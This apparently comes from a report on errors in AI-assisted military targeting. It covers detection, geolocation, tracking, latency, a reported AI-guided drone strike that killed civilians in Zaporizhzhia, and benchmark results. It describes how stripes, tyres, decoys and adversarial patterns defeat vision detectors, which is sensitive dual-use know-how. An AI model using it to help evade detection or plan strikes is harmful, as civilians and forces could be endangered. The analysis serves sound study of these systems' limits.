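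$$0.90 \times 0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 \approx 0.62$$

So 38% of entries contain at least one error, even though each stage is wrong at most 20% of the time. Improving fusion from 80% to 90% would raise the share of error-free entries from 62% to 69%, while eliminating position errors would raise it only to 65%. Even an entry that passes all four stages may be misleading about the threat, for example if it correctly identifies and locates an army truck that a farmer now owns.

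The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the stages share data. Haze that blurs the truck for the detector also makes it harder to track, and fusion uses the label to decide which reports belong to the truck. With the same four success rates, the chance that everything is right could range from 55% to 80%. It is lowest when no two errors fall on the same entry, because the error rates then add up to 45%. It reaches 80% if all the other errors fall on entries that fusion also got wrong.

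Shared data can improve the overall figure because the errors fall on fewer entries, but it does harm when someone uses one source to check another. Suppose two sources are each wrong about 10% of vehicles. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same vehicle only 1% of the time, so agreement between them is strong evidence. But if both rely on the same drone video, and the video misleads both in 8% of cases, they are wrong together about 8% of the time. In both cases, the operator sees two sources that agree.

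Operators can easily miss that two sources are really one. The morning report of launchers in the district may come from an analyst who watched the same drone's earlier footage or accepted an earlier detection by the same software. By the time the farmer's truck appears on the list, the label, the report and the "possible launcher" tag can look like three pieces of evidence when they all come from one blurry picture. A display that showed where each piece came from would at least let the operator ask whether the second source could have disagreed with the first.

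### From a box in the picture to a place on the ground

The recommendation also needs the target's position. The system estimates this from the box's place in the frame, the camera's location and direction, and the height of the terrain. An error in any of these can give a correctly identified truck the wrong position.

Karlson, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input*, measured the first kind of mistake as the distance between the centre of the detector's box and the centre of the true one. They passed a detector's output to a simulated gun turret, with targets 500 to 3,000 metres away, and concluded that the detector was a significant source of error. Accuracy tended to be better when confidence scores were higher and the two boxes overlapped more, though they found this only for their simulated system and stationary targets.

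Boxes with the same overlap can give very different position errors on the ground. If the 40-pixel truck from the first example is 8 metres long, each pixel covers 20 centimetres, so the box that sat 10 pixels too far to the right, with an IoU of 0.6, places the truck 2 metres to one side. A box 5 pixels too high also has an IoU of 0.6, but if the camera looks down at an angle of only 10 degrees, each pixel of height corresponds to about 1.15 metres of ground along the line of sight, and the box places the truck nearly 6 metres too far away. A wall that hides the lower half of the truck can cause the same error, because the detector draws its box around the visible half.

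A mistake about the camera's direction can cause a much larger position error. At a range of 3 kilometres, a one-degree mistake shifts an object's estimated position by about 52 metres. Every object in the frame shifts roughly the same way, so the trucks keep their places relative to one another and nothing looks wrong. But the system compares their positions with a map of protected sites, and a truck parked outside a clinic may appear to be in the next street, outside the no-strike zone. Fusion may also link the truck to a radio signal from a different building.

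### The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. In an August New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), Ukrainian military officials and drone experts said that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, where it selected its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. By SIPRI's definition, that would make it an autonomous weapon rather than a decision-support system, although people had chosen the gas station.

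The evidence that the drones chose their own targets is good but incomplete. Investigators found no antennas on them, and none of the half-dozen in the group was transmitting. That counts against a pilot steering by radio, but a drone flying to preset coordinates would be silent too. The drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run a vision model. It held terrain images for navigation, so its presence alone doesn't prove that it also chose targets. The strongest evidence is the code, which Ukrainian officials say they could read because the computer wasn't encrypted. They say it showed which kinds of objects the drone was trained to recognise and attack.

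Much of this relies on claims by one side in the war. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, which had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article. The evidence that Russia was testing such drones over the city is therefore stronger than the evidence that this drone chose its own target.

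Local air-defence officials say that Russia was aiming at civilian objects such as gas pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. If they are right, the attack on the gas station was intended, and software that recognised the tanks would have been working as designed. No published account claims that the software mistook people for tanks. However, the drone missed its target when it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. A more accurate classifier wouldn't have prevented this, because the immediate failure was in the drone's flight and people had already decided to send an explosive drone to a gas station in a city.

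### Kabul, and whether a detector could protect civilians

People can misjudge status without software. In Kabul in August 2021, during the American withdrawal, people watching live drone video mistook a civilian's car for a threat, and the strike killed ten civilians. The military claimed to have seen a secondary explosion, as at Barisha, but later admitted that this was wrong. Kraus writes that the strike had no assistance from Maven. He mentions no other classifier, so the case is best treated as a human misreading, though his account doesn't rule one out.

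One member of the Maven team claimed in a LinkedIn post, which Kraus quotes, that the ten would have lived if the effort to put AI on drone feeds had not been delayed, and he blamed resistance at Google. Another member, who had seen American forces attack their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. A Google engineer who had opposed the work objected that people who say AI will save lives never specify how.

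One answer to her objection is that a detector can search every part of every frame while people are concentrating on the target, as Maven did when it found the shepherd in the test video. Stopping a strike also requires less information than justifying one. The label "person" is a poor reason to attack someone, but detecting a person 20 metres from the aim point is a good reason to wait, even if that person's status is unknown.

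The detector needs training classes that cover people and civilian vehicles. A detector trained only on tanks, launchers and army trucks may not draw a box around a bus or a family. It would need many examples of people standing, sitting, lying down and half hidden, filmed from drone height in the places where the force operates, along with ambulances, buses and farm vehicles. Testers would have to report recall separately for each class, because a high average can hide a poor result for people. In Kabul, it would not have helped for a detector to correctly label the car "car".

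The expected harm also depends on how many people are present. If five people are in view and the detector has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, it will almost certainly find at least one, which is enough for a warning. But it will find all five only 59% of the time, so an estimate of harm based on its count will often be too low. It won't find anyone inside the car or behind a wall. An operator who takes a lack of detections to mean that no civilians are present could be worse off than one who has no detector.

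Friendly forces are harder to recognise by appearance. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, so a detector can identify the tank correctly without showing which side it is on. Painted markings help only if they are visible and the enemy hasn't copied them. Radio beacons and up-to-date position reports are usually better evidence, and the system has to check them before it suggests a response.

A warning must also be able to change the recommendation. If the system draws a box around a child but leaves the strike option at the top of the list, the operator has to notice the box in time. A safer design would withhold the option until someone had looked at the person. It would also use a low threshold for such warnings, since a needless pause usually does less harm than missing a civilian. A detector that could protect civilians won't necessarily do so, and Shabibi found no evidence that Maven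 had reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

Some useful distinctions require more detail than the camera can capture. At 20 centimetres per pixel, an adult seen from the side is about 8 pixels tall and a seven-year-old about 6. A developer can add "child" to the list of classes, but a two-pixel difference will often be too small for the detector to distinguish a child from an adult reliably.

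## Unfamiliar conditions and disguised targets

A detector with the right classes and a sharp enough camera can still miss a truck because there is snow on it. If nearly every army truck in the training images was green and stood on dry ground, the detector learned what trucks look like in those conditions, and its response to a snow-covered one is hard to predict. Engineers use the term distribution shift for any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

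### What can change between training and use

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) sorts the causes of distribution shift into several kinds, which often occur together. The most familiar is a change in appearance. The mix of images, $P(x)$, changes, but $P(y \mid x)$, the chance that $y$ is the correct answer for a given image $x$, stays the same. For example, snow changes how a truck looks, but it is still a truck and most people would recognise it.

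Smoke changes a truck's appearance by hiding part of its outline. Viewing angle also changes it: a truck's wheels and cab are visible from the side, but from directly above it looks like little more than a rectangle. An experimental US Air Force targeting tool performed badly in a 2021 test because the viewing angle changed. Maven's drop below 30% in bad weather was probably also due to a change in how targets looked.

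Switching to a different sensor can change an object's appearance even more. On a thermal camera, a hot engine glows and the colour of the paint disappears. Radar images record how microwaves scatter off an object, so, as Zhou and colleagues point out, methods developed for ordinary photographs often need adapting before they work on radar.

A detector can miss a familiar target in unfamiliar surroundings. If most of the army trucks in its training images were in convoys on open roads, it may have learned to rely partly on the road, and may then miss a truck parked in an orchard.

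The base rate, $P(y)$, can also change. If a detector moves from a test range full of army trucks to a district full of farm lorries, more of its alerts will be wrong. But it will still find the same share of the army trucks, because they look the same as before. So if a detector starts to miss trucks of a kind it used to find, a changed base rate can't be the reason.

Finally, the scene may contain a kind of object that was not in the training data, such as a new armoured vehicle or a pickup with a home-made rocket launcher on the back.

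### What happens when an object fits no class

For each candidate box, a detector computes a raw score for every class it knows. One common way to turn the raw scores $z$ into confidence scores is the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The detector's confidence scores always add up to 1. Suppose its classes are "tank", "army truck", "car" and "background", and the camera picks up a small tracked robot carrying ammunition, a type of object the detector has never seen. If the raw scores are 2, 0.5, 0 and 0, "tank" gets a confidence score of 0.67, and the operator sees the robot labeled as a tank. The score only means that the robot looks more like a tank than like the other classes. If the raw score for "background" were 3 instead of 0, the confidence score for "tank" would drop to 0.25, and the operator would see no detection.

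Many newer detectors score each class separately, so all the scores can be low at once. These detectors still either assign a label from their list or report nothing.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the research institute RAND, describes how Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues ran into this problem when they filmed a Jeep from a drone. None of their three detectors had a "Jeep" class, so the researchers expected each to use a more general label, such as "car". Two did label it as a vehicle, but the third often labelled it a building. An analyst who had set the system to show only vehicles would have missed those detections, even though the detector had located the Jeep correctly.

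Adding an "unknown" class is of limited help because developers can fill it only with objects they have thought of. Ordinary training also treats everything outside the labeled boxes in an image as background, so if a new launcher appears in the training footage and the annotators don't mark it, the detector learns to ignore it.

Annotators can accidentally miss even the objects they are looking for. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) rechecked a public collection of images of surface landmines and added 3,134 missing bounding boxes to the training images alone. They also removed 1,930 incorrect boxes. Correcting the labels raised one popular detector's mean average precision (mAP) by 15 to 20 percentage points on familiar test images.

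The detector can also fail to put a candidate box on an unfamiliar object, or on a familiar one in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose it normally puts a box on 95% of trucks and labels 95% of those correctly, so it correctly labels about 90% of all trucks. In snow, it puts a box on only 50% and labels 90% of those correctly, or 45% of all trucks. Perfect labelling would raise that only to 50%. Deshmukh and colleagues make the general point that improving the labelling stage can't make up for boxes that the detector never proposed. An analyst who corrects the labels on screen can't make up for them either.

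### How civilian detectors did on military footage

Military images are scarce and often secret, so it would help if detectors trained on civilian pictures worked well enough on a battlefield. In May 2026, a group of European defence companies and research institutes presented a test of this, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026). It used footage from STORE, a project funded by the European Defence Fund. The test set has 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with boxes around 5,414 people and 5,269 vehicles. The vehicles include T-62 and T-72 tanks, armoured carriers, self-propelled howitzers, and civilian cars and vans. Trees or rain partly hide some of them. The footage isn't public, so none of the detectors can have been trained on it.

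The researchers tested six versions of YOLO and two of DETR. YOLO is a family of fast detectors that process the whole image in one pass. DETR uses a transformer, a type of network that relates each part of the image to the others. Nearly all the models had been trained on COCO, a collection of 328,000 everyday photographs. The task was easier than real target recognition because a detector only had to find each object and label it a "person" or a "vehicle".

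The best model, a large version of RT-DETR, reached an average precision (AP) of 29.3%, counting a box as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5. The best versions of the other models scored about 22% to 27%. AP falls both when a detector misses objects and when it scores false alarms above real finds, so 29.3% isn't the share of objects found, but it is a poor result for such a simple task.

A stricter measure, AP@0.5:0.95, averages the AP over ten IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. On this measure, every model scored at least 58% on large images of people before any further training, but none scored above 10% on small objects seen from the air.

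"Small" here means an area under 1,024 pixels (32 by 32). The truck on the country road, at 40 by 20 pixels, would count as small. The detectors also worked at an image size of 640 by 640, and shrinking a high-definition frame to 640 pixels wide would leave that truck about 13 pixels long and 7 high. If the detector then places the box 2 pixels to one side, the IoU is 11/15, or 0.73, which fails the stricter requirements. The same 2-pixel error on a truck ten times as long gives an IoU of 0.97, which passes them all. Small objects therefore score lower both because they show less detail and because tiny errors in their boxes reduce the IoU more.

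Liezenga and colleagues also tried further training, or fine-tuning, on VisDrone, a public collection of drone images of Chinese cities and suburbs. The images show cars and pedestrians rather than tanks, but they show them from above. The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5, in per cent, for some of their models.

| Model | Air, before | Air, after | Ground, before | Ground, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
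| RT-DETR, large | 18.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 21.9 |
| RT-DETR, medium | 17.5 | 27.1 | 26.9 | 18.9 |
| D-FINE DETR | 16.9 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| YOLO-World | 15.8 | 19.2 | 28.3 | 14.6 |
| YOLO11 | 13.3 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 10.6 |

Fine-tuning made every model better at detecting objects from the air but worse at detecting them from the ground. It changes the detector's existing weights, so it can overwrite some of what the detector learned from eye-level photographs. The DETR models lost less, but even the large RT-DETR lost about as much on the ground as it gained in the air. A force that fine-tunes a detector for its drones shouldn't install the same update in its vehicles without testing it there first.

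YOLO-World lets users type in the names of the objects they want it to find, so in principle it isn't limited to the fixed list of classes. Its overall AP of 27.1% was good by the standards of this test, but typing "howitzer" doesn't help much if the model was trained on few images of howitzers.

The researchers acknowledge that all the aerial footage comes from a military site in France, in mild weather with some rain, and that all the ground footage, including the snow scenes, comes from Norway. The gap between 18.7% in the air and 29.7% on the ground could therefore come from the viewpoint, the place or the weather. The effect of fine-tuning is more certain, because each detector was tested on the same images before and after, but its cause is unclear. VisDrone may have helped in France because its images were also taken from above, or partly because French fields in mild weather look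 more like its scenes than Norwegian snow does.

Gun barrels also distort the scores. The annotators included the barrel in a tank's box, while detectors trained on civilian vehicles often left it out. If the barrel makes up 30% of the box's length, leaving it out gives an IoU of 0.7, which passes the 0.5 threshold but fails thresholds above 0.7. If the barrel points diagonally, it can also make up 30% of the box's height, and the IoU drops to 0.49, just below the 0.5 threshold. The difference would matter little to a crew, since the box is on the tank either way. But about half the marked objects are people, so barrels can explain only part of the low scores.

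### A landmine detector on new ground

The STORE test measures how well civilian detectors do on military footage, but not how much worse they do there than on images like those they were trained on. Research on finding landmines with drones makes that kind of comparison. This research is for humanitarian demining rather than combat, but the task is similar because the drone has to find small objects that blend into the ground.

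In June 2026, Binghamton University (2026) announced *Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines*, a study by Sharifa Karwandyar, Thomas Pingel and Alex Nikulin in the journal Geomatics. The researchers trained a YOLO detector on images of the PFM-1, a Soviet-era plastic mine about the size of a phone that is scattered from the air. They then tested it on a separate set of images, using an inert mine and 3D-printed replicas.

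Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing*, reports that the detector's recall was 93% in the ordinary test but 24% on the separate images. The abstract of the paper by Karwandyar et al. gives 76–88% for several versions of the detector on validation images, so the 93% may come from a different part of the data. Either way, a detector that had found at least three-quarters of the mines found less than a quarter on new ground.

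Meanwhile, precision, the share of alerts that were correct, rose from 57% to 74%. In a field with 100 mines, the detector would find 93 mines and raise about 70 false alarms at the earlier rates, but find only 24 mines and raise about 8 false alarms at the later ones. Someone who judged the detector only by its alerts would conclude that it had improved, because a larger share of them were correct and the 76 missed mines would not appear on the screen.

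A second version of the detector was also trained on the everyday objects in COCO, which should help it tell mines from clutter. It had fewer false alarms for each mine it found, but its recall fell even further, from 85% to 14%.

Small details seem to have affected detection. In one comparison, the detector did somewhat better on the replicas than on inert mines. The researchers suspect the cause was the shade of the paint or a letter cut into the inert mines to mark them as training devices, though few people would mistake a mine for a different object because of either.

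Lekhak and colleagues found a milder drop. They trained their detectors on images from Italy, and the unfamiliar images came from the United States, where the slopes, vegetation and camera angles were different. Of 35 detector configurations, the best on familiar images had an mAP of 0.908. A different model did best on the American images, with an mAP of 0.799 and a recall of 67.5%. A force that chose its detector by the results on familiar images would therefore not have picked the best one for the American images.

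The drop may be larger than it looks, because 81% of the American test images contained a mine, compared with about 27% of the familiar ones. With fewer empty images, a detector has fewer chances to raise false alarms for each mine it finds, which increases the mAP even if it is no better at recognising mines.

A clerical error in the original collection made detectors look worse than they were. The Italian labels numbered two types of mine 0 and 1, and the American labels swapped the numbers, so a detector that named a mine correctly got no credit. Correcting this alone raised the average mAP of one family of detectors by about 25 points. Some of what looks like distribution shift is therefore labeling error, and it is worth checking the labels before spending money on a new detector.

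### What more training images can fix

Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images from the intended setting is still crucial. This is probably right, but their experiment shows only that the civilian training they tried wasn't enough. They didn't train any of the detectors on military images from that setting, so they couldn't measure how much a few thousand pictures of tanks in the snow, for example, would help.

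Getting those pictures is difficult. Ten types of vehicle in four seasons, at three times of day, from five angles and with two sensors make 1,200 combinations, which would require 120,000 images at 100 per combination. A force may have only a handful of photographs of the enemy's newest vehicle.

Synthetic images can fill some of the gaps. A developer builds a 3D model of the vehicle, places it in a computer-generated landscape and renders it in whatever weather, light or position is missing. Because the vehicle's position in the scene is already known, software can draw the box around it automatically and more precisely than a person would.

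Detectors trained on synthetic images often do much worse on real ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) treats this as another form of distribution shift, in which object appearance, sensor behaviour and background clutter differ. A rendered tank may look too clean, or the camera noise may be too even, and a detector can learn to depend on these features.

Mixing synthetic and real images works better. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) summarizes the military research, describing clear gains when synthetic images supplement real ones and stating that both realism and variety affect the result. In the related field of drone detection, *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025) lists mixed training and fine-tuning on real images as the usual remedies.

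The best mix of real and synthetic training images depends on which images developers test on. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) shows this with civilian traffic. Detectors trained on a balanced mix did best when about half the test images were synthetic, but when all the test images were real, performance rose roughly in line with the share of real images in the training data. A developer who tests partly on synthetic images may therefore train on too many of them.

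Synthetic data also can't include anything nobody has thought to model. An artist can render a known tank in fog, but not the improvised metal cage that a crew will weld onto it next month. The first useful pictures of a modified vehicle usually have to come from the front line, after the detector has already had trouble recognizing it.

### Paint, decoys and the race to retrain

An enemy can change the appearance of its vehicles to defeat a detector. In 2026, RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported that Russian forces in occupied Ukraine were painting bold stripes on their trucks. Experts told the broadcaster that the stripes were meant to confuse the software of Ukrainian drones, which were attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, on roads that civilians also use. The stripes resemble the "dazzle" patterns painted on First World War ships to make their course hard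 to judge.

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, explained that the paint makes the trucks look unlike the examples in the classifier's training data. People can still easily recognize the trucks, and they probably notice a striped one more readily than a green one, so the paint makes sense only if the Russians fear the software more than the person watching the video.

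That may be a reasonable bet when one operator oversees several drones. The operator can't watch every feed closely and depends on the software to point out vehicles. A truck the detector misses might drive past without anybody looking at it.

No one has published measurements of how well the stripes work. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, said they would certainly affect a detector that had no such patterns in its database. The size of the effect depends on what the detector learned. Stripes could make a large difference if it relies on green paint and the letter Z that marks many Russian vehicles, but very little if it relies on the shape of the cab and wheels.

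Developers could train a detector to rely on shape rather than paint by giving the trucks in its training images random colours and patterns. But paint is also one of the few visible signs that a truck is civilian. If the farmer with the army-surplus truck repaints it bright blue so that nobody mistakes it for a military one, a detector that has learned to ignore paint will still label it "military truck". De Cubber similarly said that a detector trained on military buses shouldn't label school buses as military.

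The other answer is to retrain the detector on striped trucks. Humphreys estimated that this would take thousands of images, after which the Russians could change the pattern and the detector would need retraining again. They may already be changing it, as later pictures show a truck with black-and-white swirls.

Retraining can work well once engineers know what they are facing. In a simulation with radar images, Zhang and colleagues found that reflectors on vehicles cut a detector's mean average precision (mAP), a measure of detection accuracy, from 57% to 32%. Training the detector on examples with reflectors brought its mAP back up to 56%.

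How long a new disguise works depends on how quickly the detector is updated. Suppose the enemy changes its paint every 30 days. If the other side needs 10 days to notice and 14 days to collect images, retrain and install the new detector, its detector will be weakened for 24 of every 30 days. Noticing within 2 days would reduce that to 16 days, even if retraining were no faster. Zhang and colleagues expect software fixes to take days or weeks, but say the time needed to discover the problem varies widely and depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts. A missed truck raises no alert, so somebody has to look through video in which the system found nothing.

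Simple disguises can work. In 2023, Russia began laying tyres on the wings of valuable aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that this made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. Nets, branches and smoke are older methods, and they hide a vehicle from people as well as from software. A person has a fair chance of correcting a detector fooled by the stripes or tyres, but a good net may fool both.

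Decoys are meant to cause false alarms rather than misses. Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. A detector that flags a convincing decoy is in a sense working correctly, because the decoy has the shape the detector was trained to find.

Decoys can undo much of the benefit of a good detector. The better detector in the earlier example gave 18 true alerts and 10 false ones, a precision of 64%. If the enemy adds 20 decoys and the detector marks 18 of them, precision falls to 39%. Raising the threshold won't help, because a good decoy scores as high as a real vehicle. The extra views that expose a truck-shaped rock also expose decoys, if there is time to get them. A painted outline has no height, and a dummy tank may have no warm engine.

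### Adversarial patterns in the laboratory and outdoors

Researchers have developed a more specialised disguise called an adversarial pattern, which is calculated to confuse a detector rather than guessed at, as stripes are. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. The same mathematics can be applied to the picture to find changes that would increase those errors. In one well-known case, the surface pattern on a 3D-printed turtle led a vision system to label the turtle a rifle.

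In a laboratory test, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to sort simple pictures into ten classes with 73% accuracy. An attacker who knew everything about the network could use such patterns to reduce its accuracy to 8%. Accuracy could still fall to 18% when the attacker didn't know the network's design and had to build a substitute from different data. Keeping a military detector's design secret therefore gives some protection, but not much.

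The researchers designed patterns to fool the three detectors they used on the Jeep, again with full knowledge of each one. Adding the patterns to the images by computer cut the detection rate to almost zero. The results were very different outdoors, where the researchers put printed patterns on the Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. The patterns disrupted the detectors at low altitude, and in one case the Jeep registered as two separate objects. Above about 100 feet, the patterns stopped working because the camera could no longer capture them clearly.

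A surveillance aircraft may fly at 25,000 feet, 250 times higher, so with the same camera a pattern would have to be 250 times wider to look the same size. A military aircraft has a better lens, which would reduce that factor, but Zhang and colleagues still estimate that a useful pattern might have to be as large as a football field, too large for a moving vehicle. They conclude that adversarial patterns are less of a threat to military systems than the academic literature implies, and that ordinary ways of hiding are often cheaper and more effective.

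Their case against patterns on moving vehicles also includes a less convincing calculation. They argue that even if a pattern worked 99% of the time, the detector would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, which is enough for clever software to follow it. The figure is correct for video at thirty frames a second if each frame is an independent chance. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. And a system that requires three detections in five frames, to cut false alarms, would discard a single detection every few seconds, which would help to hide the vehicle.

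The trial involved one vehicle and three detectors, and the report's latest sources date from 2022. Its reassuring findings apply best to high-altitude surveillance, which the researchers had in mind. Small drones and vehicle-mounted cameras often see their targets from much closer, at distances where the printed patterns did have some effect. The patterns are still impractical because the user has to guess the detector, angle and light correctly, and a software update can make a pattern ineffective. A net is a simpler way to hide a truck for a few hours.

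## Late images, lost tracks and outdated records

Even when a detector recognises a truck correctly, it reports where the truck was when the camera recorded it. "Real-time" video always has some delay too. A delay short enough to ignore for a parked truck may be far too long for a moving one.

### How the delay adds up

Latency is the time between a sensor recording a scene and someone acting on the result. The camera takes time to gather light for each frame. Software then has to compress the video, and the radio link has to send it, which takes longer if poor reception means sending data again. The detector has to process the frame, the screen has to show the result, and a person has to notice it, understand it and decide. The table gives invented delays for a vehicle moving at 15 metres a second, or 54 kilometres an hour.

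| Stage | Delay | Distance the vehicle moves |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.02 s | 0.3 m |
| Compression | 0.15 s | 2.25 m |
| Radio link | 0.40 s | 6 m |
| Inference (running the detector) | 0.08 s | 1.2 m |
| Display | 0.05 s | 0.75 m |
| Human decision | 1.30 s | 19.5 m |
| Total | 2.00 s | 30 m |

By the time the operator acts, the vehicle is 30 metres from where the picture showed it, almost four times the length of an 8-metre truck. A detector twice as fast would reduce that distance by only 60 centimetres, because the operator causes most of the delay. The faster detector would make far more difference to the drone's onboard software for keeping the camera pointed at the vehicle. That software works without the link or the operator, so its delay is a tenth of a second, most of it from the detector.

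The system can compensate by predicting where the vehicle is now. The simplest method multiplies its last known speed by the delay and moves the track forward by that distance, which works perfectly as long as the vehicle doesn't speed up, brake or turn. If it accelerates at a constant rate $a$ for a time $t$, the prediction is wrong by

$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^2$$

If the truck accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, the error is 6 metres after 2 seconds and 150 metres after 10. The 150-metre error is an outer limit, since a truck that accelerated for that long would reach 162 kilometres an hour. Braking is more realistic. A truck braking at the same rate stops after 5 seconds and 37.5 metres, but its predicted position after 10 seconds is 150 metres away, so the error is still about 112 metres.

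The error grows with the square of the delay, so a delay five times as long makes the error 25 times as large. On open ground, where the vehicle can turn either way, the area that might contain it becomes 625 times as large.

Prediction also depends on knowing how old the picture is. If the system corrects for its usual 0.7 seconds of machine delay, but a crowded radio link stretches that to 2.7 seconds, the vehicle will be 30 metres further on than predicted, even if its speed never changed. *DaDe* (2022), a paper on detectors for changing delays, warns that any extra delay widens the gap between the results and the surroundings and can lead to bad decisions. To correct for the true delay, the system needs a time stamp that the camera adds to each frame, because one added on arrival leaves out the time the frame spent in transit.

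### A larger model or a faster one

A small drone can carry only a small computer because weight and power use both shorten its flight. A larger detector usually finds more targets but takes longer to process each frame. Developers can speed it up by pruning it, which removes connections that contribute little, or by quantisation, which stores its numbers with fewer digits. Both can reduce accuracy. Developers can also shrink the image. Halving its width and height cuts the work to roughly a quarter, but also reduces the 40-by-20-pixel truck from 800 pixels to 200. Sending the video to a larger computer on the ground avoids this trade-off but adds the compression and link delays, and detection stops if the link fails.

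An ordinary accuracy test favours larger, slower models because it compares the detector's answer with the frame it was given, however long the answer took. In *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020), Li, Wang and Ramanan proposed a test that includes the delay. The detector receives frames as they arrive and stores its latest estimate of the scene. The test continuously compares that estimate with where the objects are at that moment, so while the detector is processing a new frame, it is scored on its previous answer. The resulting score is called streaming average precision.

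Suppose the truck drives across the picture at 15 metres a second, or 75 pixels a second at 20 centimetres per pixel. The camera records 30 frames a second. A fast detector takes 20 milliseconds per frame and finds 70% of trucks, while a slow one takes 200 milliseconds and finds 90%. Both place their boxes exactly where the trucks they find appear in the frame they received.

The fast detector's box trails the truck by at most 4 pixels before the next box replaces it, so its IoU (the overlap measure) is at least 0.82. The slow detector's box is 15 pixels behind when it appears, with an IoU of 0.45, and 30 pixels behind when the next box replaces it, with an IoU of 0.14. If a detection needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count, the slow detector finds 90% of these trucks in the ordinary test and none in the streaming test. With parked trucks and a steady camera, it would find 90% in both tests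 and outperform the fast detector.

When an object moves sideways, a box that fitted it perfectly falls below an IoU of 0.5 once the object has moved a third of its own length. The truck moves that far in 0.18 seconds, and zooming in doesn't help, because it enlarges the truck and its movement equally. A person half a metre wide, walking at 1.5 metres a second, leaves the box behind even sooner, in 0.11 seconds. A box that lags a little is still good enough for a crew that only wants to know which way to look, but not for software that steers by it.

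Later work tried to make detectors predict as well as detect. As *DaDe* describes it, *StreamYOLO* (2022) reduced the problem to building a detector that finishes before the next frame and training it to output where objects will be in that frame. It achieved the best results of its time, but it only predicts one frame ahead, so it can fail badly if processing takes longer than that. If a busy computer takes six frames' time to process an image, the prediction is five frames out of date when it is ready.

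*StreamYOLO* also compared YOLOX, a fast detector, with the slower Mask R-CNN at several image sizes. With small images, each detector performed about the same in the streaming test as in the ordinary one, because both could keep up with the camera. *FOVEA* (2021) warps each frame as it shrinks it, magnifying some parts so that they keep more detail. This can help with small objects if the software magnifies the right part.

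The best compromise between speed and accuracy also changes from moment to moment. *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) found that the surroundings strongly affect streaming accuracy, and adjusted the system as it ran instead of keeping the settings that did best on average. A drone could likewise use a slow, accurate model while watching a parked convoy and switch to a faster one when the convoy moved off.

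This research was mostly about self-driving cars, and *FOVEA* ran its comparison on a desktop graphics card that needs far more power than a small drone can spare. A detector that keeps up with the camera on that card may fall several frames behind on the drone. The general lesson still applies, but a force has to measure the delays on the computer the drone will carry.

### How a track goes wrong

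A track joins detections over time, so it can be wrong even when every detection is right. The most common cause of such errors is occlusion, when something hides the object from the camera.

Suppose a truck travelling at 15 metres a second disappears behind a wood for 4 seconds. If it can brake or accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, it may reappear up to 24 metres ahead of or behind its predicted position. A tracker that accepts any vehicle in that 48-metre stretch will not miss the truck, but if there is one other vehicle every 100 metres, nearly half the time another vehicle will also be in the stretch and could be mistaken for the truck. A tracker that searches a shorter stretch makes fewer wrong matches, but if the truck has braked hard, it drops the original track and gives the truck a new track number.

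When a system loses track of an object and later gives it a new track number, it can lose what operators have learned about that object. Suppose an operator has marked track 17 as a farmer's truck. If the truck goes into a wood and comes out as track 31, the note stays with track 17. The detector labels the truck "military truck" again, and the next operator has to discover the mistake again.

A tracker can also swap the identities of two vehicles. Suppose an army truck doing 15 metres a second is 20 metres behind the farmer's truck, which is doing 10, when both go behind the wood for 8 seconds. The tracker predicts that the army truck will be 120 metres past the point where it disappeared, and the farmer's truck 100 metres past that point. But the army truck slows down instead of overtaking, so it is at 80 metres and the farmer's truck is at 100.

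Many trackers choose the match with the smallest sum of squared distances between predictions and detections. In the correct match, the army truck is detected 40 metres from its predicted position and the farmer's truck exactly at its own, so the sum is 1,600. In the swapped match, each detection is 20 metres from the prediction it is paired with, so the sum is only 800. The tracker therefore swaps the trucks and gives the farmer's the army truck's label and history. Comparing the vehicles' appearance would usually prevent the swap, but it doesn't here because the farmer's truck is army surplus.

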